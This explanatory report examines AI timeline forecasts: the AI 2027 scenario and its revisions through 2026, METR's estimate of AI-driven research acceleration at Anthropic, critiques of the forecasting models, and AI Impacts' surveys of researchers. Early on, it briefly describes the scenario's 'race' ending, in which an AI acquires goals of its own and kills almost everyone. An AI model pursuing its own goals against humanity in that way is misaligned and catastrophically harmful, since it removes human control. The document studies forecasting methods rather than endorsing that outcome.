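The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. In mid-2025 companies sell AI agents that bungle everyday errands, while more specialised agents save programmers hours or days of work. By the end of that year OpenBrain is building data centres to train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. AI takes over much of the coding in early 2026, and that summer the Chinese government combines its scattered AI projects. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI codes better than its best engineers. By August it does an AI researcher's whole job better than any person, and by December it is superintelligent.

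AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development, and its AI, which has acquired goals of its own, eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to make its systems safer, and people stay in control. The team wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show how things might go better from roughly the same start.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted that models would write out their reasoning, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips and that training runs would cost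 $100 million.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to get most of its details wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular kind of goals that the AI ends up with. The pace of events is a fairer test of the scenario.

### How the authors got their dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo started with the "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. One of their methods was to extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons to a task length that only such an AI could manage.

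If AI can now do one-hour tasks and a superhuman coder must be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, then the length of tasks AI can do has to double eleven times. That would take 77 months at seven months per doubling, the pace METR first measured, or 44 months at four months per doubling.

AI 2027 also suggested that the doublings might get quicker, because an AI that can finish a one-year project may need to learn very little more to finish a two-year one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, eleven doublings take about 27 months. Critics soon noticed that this superexponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 40 months in this example.

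Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast the rest of the scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*, assuming that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that developers got no more compute for training after that. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI and how many times faster AI would make them.

| Milestone | Years of human work to reach the next one | How much AI speeds up research | Median forecast date | Date in the story |
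|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 (15% chance of none) | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25 times | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250 times | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | | 2,000 times | April 2028 | December 2027 |

A superhuman coder would write code perhaps 100 times faster than people. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this would make research only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

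A simplified version of their simulation shows how a century of work fits into a year. If the speed-up grows by a constant proportion from m₁ to m₂ while the work is going on, then T years of human work take:

calendar years = T × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

With T = 4 years of human research and a speed-up that rises from 5 to 25, the first step takes about five months. The next step, which is 19 years of human research, takes less than four months, and the last, which is 95 years, takes two months. In total, 118 years of human research are done in about ten months.

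The forecast meant to support the AI 2027 story had a median of about a year, and its 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Its median date was four months later than the story's. Four forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the first step, compared with 0.3 years in the AI 2027 forecast.

### The critics of the 2025 model

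Oddly, the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. In the example above, infinitely many doublings take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The eleven doublings needed to reach one working year take 27 months, and raising the target to a hundred working years adds only six. Starting with an AI that can do one-minute tasks instead of one-hour tasks also adds about six months. The choice of curve therefore largely determines the date, and METR's measurements have little effect on it.

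Critics made this objection at length in 2025, and Lifland accepted some of their points and agreed to change the write-up, but the forecasters kept the idea of a superexponential curve. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and at that point its horizon has no upper limit, so the curve has to bend upwards somewhere. This is a good reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend will come. By August 2026 the forecasters themselves listed disagreement over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the method.

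*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticizes the other half of the forecast, the speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, automating 90% of research can make it at most ten times faster. A 250-fold speed-up is possible only if the part that isn't sped up is at most 0.4% of the original work, and a 2,000-fold speed-up only if it is at most 0.05%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this at the first milestone, where they cut a 100-fold gain in coding to a fivefold gain in research. For the later milestones, they argue that a superhuman researcher does the whole job, including choosing experiments, so no slow human part is left. But the experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips. The 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups depend on the assumption that much better researchers would learn far more from each experiment, and nobody has direct evidence about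 that.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers and much of the press took 2027 to be the date the authors expected, partly because of the scenario's title. 2027 was their modal year, but their medians were later, and they added a note explaining this in November 2025. When a critic argued in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that such AI would take longer, one of the team replied, "we actually all agree on that", and asked for the critic's own median.

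Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the AI 2027 scenario. In December 2025, the group published a new model with a median of 2032. To readers who had taken 2027 as the prediction, this looked like a five-year delay. Lifland's own median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2030 to mid-2032, and the new forecast was for a slightly easier milestone.

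There is also reason to expect a story like this to run fast. Suppose it has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking two months and a 30% chance of taking eight. If the forecaster always writes down the most likely outcome, the story lasts 20 months, but the average is 38 months, and the chance that all ten steps go quickly is under 3%. The authors replied that by "mode" they meant the peak of their forecast for the year of arrival, not the sum of the most likely step lengths.

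### The revisions since publication

The table gives each forecaster's published medians. The Automated Coder milestone replaced the superhuman coder in December 2025, and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone than either. Brendan Halstead gave his first forecast in August 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 | |
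| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid 2032, then early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the group's December 2025 model, which moved the median forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Most of the shift came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI progress. The forecasters now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could do all the coding. For example, if five years of work remain at the ordinary pace, an average speed-up of 1.5 times shortens them to 3.3 years, while one of 1.1 times shortens them only to 4.5.

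The new model still began with METR's time horizons, but it allowed for slower growth in compute and staff. It also separated coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, at which point it is a Superhuman AI Researcher. Progress then speeds up or fizzles out depending on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

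Both forecasters weighed the model's result against their own judgment. Lifland's settings gave late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he added a year and a half to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo felt strongly that the milestone was less than five years away but decided to trust the model more than his intuition. Given what happened in 2026, his intuition was probably more accurate.

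### Faster growth in time horizons

METR's measurements pushed the dates earlier again within four months. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and estimated the horizons again. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. Because older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon grows about tenfold a year at 109 days and about 17-fold at 89 days, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months.

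Newer models stayed on the faster trend. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a 2026 explainer, reported that the longest 50% horizon was then 12 hours, close to the longest METR could measure. Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for moving their dates in April:

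- They switched to METR's new measurements.
- They added three new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The last of these is the easiest to dispute, because it is a judgement about one model and not a measurement. But it probably mattered less than the doubling time. Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour at the start of 2026 and doubled at regular intervals. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each and 50 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one year then saves another six months. Lifland's median moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, although Lifland had not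 lowered the requirement.

### Coding speed and revenue

By August, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well, and nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways of estimating when one would arrive.

One was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The other, their favourite, was the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the gain, meaning the factor minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

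months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for today's speed-up (u), 20 for the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give (U), and 5 months for the doubling time (D). The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because the growth speeds up as AI takes over the last coding tasks.

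The weakest input is the current speed-up from AI. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 on average. A METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because the people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the forecast is September 2027 with a speed-up of 4 and May 2029 with a speed-up of 1.2.

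Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its authors might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The other forecasters were much less sure than he was. Kokotajlo's forecast left a 10% chance of a date later than April 2030, while the equivalent date was 2050 for Halstead and 2070 for Lifland.

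From August on, their dates all assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Until then, some of them had assumed this and others had not thought much about it.

### Marking the scenario against events

The authors also compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. In April 2026 they estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace through 2025, which would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in 2028. In August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

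These percentages average very different things. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted amount. Revenue was at 80% of the predicted level. The reply was that the leading companies' revenue had kept rising and now exceeded the prediction. That addresses revenue but not the research speed-up, which drives the second half of the scenario.

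The scenario's predictions of events had mixed accuracy. The authors thought the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The mid-2026 section was "more of a miss", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects. The leading AI companies had also not reached the level of security in the story. The worst error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey the authors chose.

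### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then published its own estimate of the research speed-up. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the work.

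METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and considerably weaken the finding, or it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

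METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls on the company's chat system. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress would need a labour speed-up of roughly that size.

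METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

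Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR complained that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

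Even so, METR had more access than any earlier outside investigator, and its staff had not expected to find much. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more about six weeks before the report came out.

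### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They inferred from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with a pace of 1.9 if AI accounts for four fifths of the 0.9 increase, since 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. In the original scenario it comes about five months later. So progress was now ahead of the scenario on the measure where it had looked worst in the spring. The crude 2025 model had also predicted the speed-up more accurately than its replacement,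 which gave later dates mainly because it predicted smaller speed-ups.

The group estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | mid 2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI can do | late 2027 |
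| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because it allows for AI further speeding up its own development. If the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moves later.

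Nearly every method in the table uses data from Anthropic, either directly or through METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's index overstates recent progress, most of these dates are too early. The last method also relies on a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just been badly wrong. The group looked for the cause of the error but could not settle on one.

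A forecaster who took the old 4% seriously should not have jumped straight to believing in the speed-up. Suppose that an investigation like METR's reports a large speed-up 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. The chance that the speed-up is real then rises from 4% to:

0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

If false alarms happen only 2% of the time, the probability rises to about 63%. To change their forecast as much as this group did, someone would have to trust METR's work a lot, doubt their own earlier model, or have other evidence, and the group had some of each. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been saying that their research was getting faster, and the group described METR's report as the biggest influence but not the only one.

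### Short tasks inside the companies

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam made the most detailed case against the new dates. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the forecasts with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their own companies. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, it did so on tasks that take nine minutes. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original scenario's horizons were more than 100 times too long.

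A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in about 20 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This claim depends on a few months of data from one company, since Google has published figures for only one period. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for tasks that were impossible or badly described.

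The gap exists partly because METR times people who are new to a project, and the companies' own experts are much faster, as Naam acknowledges. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written before Naam's article, put the horizon on typical company tasks at a half or a third of METR's, with no sign that the gap was growing quickly. It put the horizon on software tasks with easily checked results at about 20 times METR's.

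The 80% standard also matters because two sets of tasks with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If success on messy company work depends less on task length and more on luck, so that the slope β in METR's formula is 0.4 instead of 0.86, the 80% horizon for that work would be only about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon. For the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizons would then differ about sixfold.

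Naam and METR could both be right about the present. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that needs checking every 15 minutes can still save a lot of time. A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, has to work without people. If internal horizons keep growing as slowly as Naam says, AI could keep research running at twice the pace for years without reaching that milestone. The forecasters expect the remaining human work to disappear quickly, but the published data cannot yet show whether it will.

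Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but could not publish most of its reasons for crediting AI, so the disagreement will be hard to settle until more of them are public.

### The odds for 2027

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that progress has accelerated but thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. Without any attempt to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

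His forecast and the project's may differ by only a few months. Medians of November 2027 and March 2028 are nearly the same forecast, but only a forecaster with the first would say that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

Small differences in the rate of acceleration move the date by more than that. Suppose the milestone is three years away at the old pace. If Anthropic keeps working at twice that pace, it reaches the milestone in May 2028. If its pace also doubles every year from now on, it gets there in November 2027. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range, and stays constant, it gets there in early 2029.

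## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers about what they expect from AI. Between the first and last surveys, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

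The respondents know the technology well, but they are not trained forecasters, and the whole questionnaire takes them about 15 minutes. Small changes in wording can shift their predicted dates by decades.

### The four rounds

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. In 2022 it contacted a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 responded. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that round, which received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. A 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also covers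 the 2022 round.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

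Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions have barely changed since 2016, apart from additions and small updates to some task descriptions. When answering about HLMI, respondents should ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major disruption.

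| Round | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Later papers give the 2022 survey's estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2060 instead of 2059, because AI Impacts changed its code and cleaned the data differently. Sources therefore report the drop to 2047 as either 12 or 13 years.

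AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* described the timeline to HLMI as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait had shortened by that much, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date was only two years earlier. Most of the change in the date came after the summer of 2022, when it moved 17 years earlier in two and a half years.

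### How three numbers become a date

No respondent draws a curve. Each one types three numbers for each milestone, and the analysts do the rest.

AI Impacts asks a random half of the respondents in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person keeps the same format throughout the questionnaire.

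The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, in which the chance of arrival around time t is proportional to:

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the number of years after the survey, k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it. Adding up these chances as far as year t gives F(t), the chance of arrival by then. A computer finds the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible, where each p is a probability and each t is the matching year:

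(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Finally, the analysts take the unweighted average of all respondents' F for each future year and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. In 2023, the average included 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for full automation, because AI Impacts gives most questions to only some of the respondents.

Averaging probabilities makes more sense than averaging years because some people answer "never", which the analysts record as 100 million years. A few such answers push the mean date for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years from now.

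AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023, so others can change these steps and see the effect. Tom Adamczewski did this in a 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts and found that the gamma distribution can match two points exactly but not always three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But the combined result hardly changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

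The way of averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers give these chances of HLMI:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 10% | 60% | 14.4% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 5% | 80% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 98% |

A single enthusiast raises the mean probability for early years and a single sceptic lowers it for late years, so averaging by the mean, as AI Impacts does, gives a more spread-out forecast than taking the median. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also combined the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation, weighting them equally, because he thought they were two versions of one question.

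| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

When he runs the original method, he gets 2110 for full automation instead of the published 2116. Nearly all of the delay from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the answers about full automation, since his averaging method gives much the same 50% dates as the original when he analyses the two questions separately. His use of the median mainly affects the ends of the forecast. The combined 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the original 80% date for either question, and blending the two sets of answers could not cause that by itself. The choice of average probably also explains why 80,000 Hours gives 2079 as the 20% date for full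 automation, while the original method gives 2051.

The largest effect within the HLMI question comes before any analysis. These are the median answers from 2023:

| Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance in 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance in 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

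AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, yet one group's median answer puts the 50% point at 2043 and the other's puts it at 2063. After fitting and averaging, the 50% points are 17 and 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. The dates in the question may influence people, since someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume that a sensible forecast spreads its probability over that range. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight, and the published 2047 combines two answers about 17 years apart.

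### Every task and every occupation

The second question is when full automation of labour will arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations consist of tasks, this should happen no later than HLMI, when machines could do every task. Yet researchers have put it later than HLMI in every round, by 75 years in 2016, about 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

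Mowshowitz noted in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, that the two answers look strange together, because they imply that machines would be better than people at everything, including AI research, for two human generations before they could take over every job.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. A difference in wording may contribute, though a rough calculation suggests that it cannot explain much. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues undisturbed, so someone who expects a war or a collapse might give a much later date for full automation. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science continued undisturbed, and full automation a 20% chance by 2051 with no such condition. If HLMI brings full automation with it, the chance that science continues undisturbed, multiplied by 50%, cannot exceed 20%,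 so that chance is at most 40%. For the wording to explain the gap, researchers would have to give at least a 60% chance to a major disruption of science within about 25 years.

The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Somebody who has just thought about surgery will probably be more cautious than somebody who has thought only about "tasks". The most common answers for the last job were in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many AI researchers evidently thought that work close to their own would be among the last automated.

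Some respondents may also have misread the question. In trial interviews for the survey, Grace and colleagues got the impression that people might include physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. People might also imagine firms actually replacing their staff, although the instructions for both questions say to consider only feasibility.

A third question in the same survey led to a date much closer to the one for HLMI than to the one for full automation. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would cover the rest in another 20 at the same pace. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The comparison is loose, because it concerns one area at a time and ignores any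 acceleration. Still, it suggests that the full automation forecast is the outlier.

Opinion about full automation is also more polarised. Adamczewski found that many respondents put the chance of it by 2100 close to zero and many others close to 100%, with fewer in between, so the group's 50% date of 2116 reflects hardly anyone's view.

People mostly quote the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven of them gave a figure for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI figure, and one gave both. The HLMI date may well be the better one, but readers who see it alone won't learn that the same researchers gave a date 69 years later when asked about jobs.

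### The jump between 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third rounds, and Google and Anthropic launched their own chatbots. In the third round, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 13 years earlier than the revised 2022 figure. The new models are the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also changed the survey in 2023, recruiting researchers from six venues instead of two.

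Including more venues does not seem to have affected the 2023 survey's results. In every comparison Grace and colleagues made, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the full sample.

A different set of people answered each survey, so chance could have contributed to the difference in their answers. Grace and colleagues checked this for the respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, using Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the extreme answers. For HLMI, the p-value was 0.0001, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about 1 in 10,000 samples if the two populations held the same views. For full automation, the p-value was 0.0052, or about 1 in 200.

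A change in the mix of respondents is also too weak to explain the jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the largest regional difference that Grace and colleagues report, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the others. Even if the share of these researchers had gone from none to all, the date would have moved by only about 11 years. The two answer formats cannot explain the jump either, because even the format that gave the later date in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with the combined 37 years of 2022.

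Researchers' forecasts changed less for particular tasks than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Respondents expected AI to manage most of these tasks within ten years, which left the dates less room to move, but the 11 later dates don't fit a simple account of faster progress. AI Impacts also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and 15 of them had later dates in 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date for HLMI had moved earlier.

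Researchers' impressions of their own fields hardly changed either. The share who said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The median estimates of the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI also stayed the same, at 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the same six venues, and the forecast date moved another five years earlier. If the 2023 jump had been a passing reaction to publicity, the date should have moved later again as the excitement became familiar. Widespread discussion of AGI in 2023 may have influenced researchers' forecasts, but that year's survey cannot separate the effect of using GPT-4 from the effect of reading about it.

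Researchers may also have reacted too slowly before 2023. The survey's forecast date moved by only a year or two between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in 2020 and language models became able to write fluent text during that period. By contrast, Cotra moved her median forecast in 2022 to a date ten years earlier.

The respondents did not appear to be using a compute model like Cotra's. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade if researchers had had half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or fewer new algorithms least, but they gave all five inputs substantial weight. Many answered 0% or 100%, so some probably misunderstood the question. By Epoch AI's figures, the yearly gain from algorithms is almost as large as the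 growth in physical compute.

### Disagreement behind the average

The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average. It narrows as the number of respondents grows, even if they disagree as much as before, so a narrow band does not show that they agree. According to Adamczewski, a band that covered 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart.

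Among the 2023 respondents who gave years, the middle 70% put the year when HLMI would be 50% likely between 7 and 50 years away, roughly 2030 to 2073. Among those who gave probabilities, the middle 70% put the chance of HLMI within 40 years between 10% and 95%. When Adamczewski combined the forecasts for HLMI and full automation, the chance by 2048 was below 1% in a quarter of them and above 60% in another quarter.

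The surveyed researchers underestimated this spread. Grace and colleagues report that respondents disagreed on almost every question, but when the 2023 survey asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

The average of many poor guesses can be accurate if their errors cancel out. The effects of question wording show that some of the errors are shared. If one format makes most people give a later date, adding another thousand respondents won't correct the error. Part of the spread in answers also reflects wording rather than settled differences of opinion, and Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined.

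### The researchers who did not answer

Even in the best-documented round, 85% of the invited researchers did not reply, and their views might differ from those of the 15% who did. If, for example, the respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the others would have given it 30%, the figure for the whole field would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%. A low response rate does not bias the result if the two groups agree, but readers cannot tell from the answers alone whether they do.

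The response rate is ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

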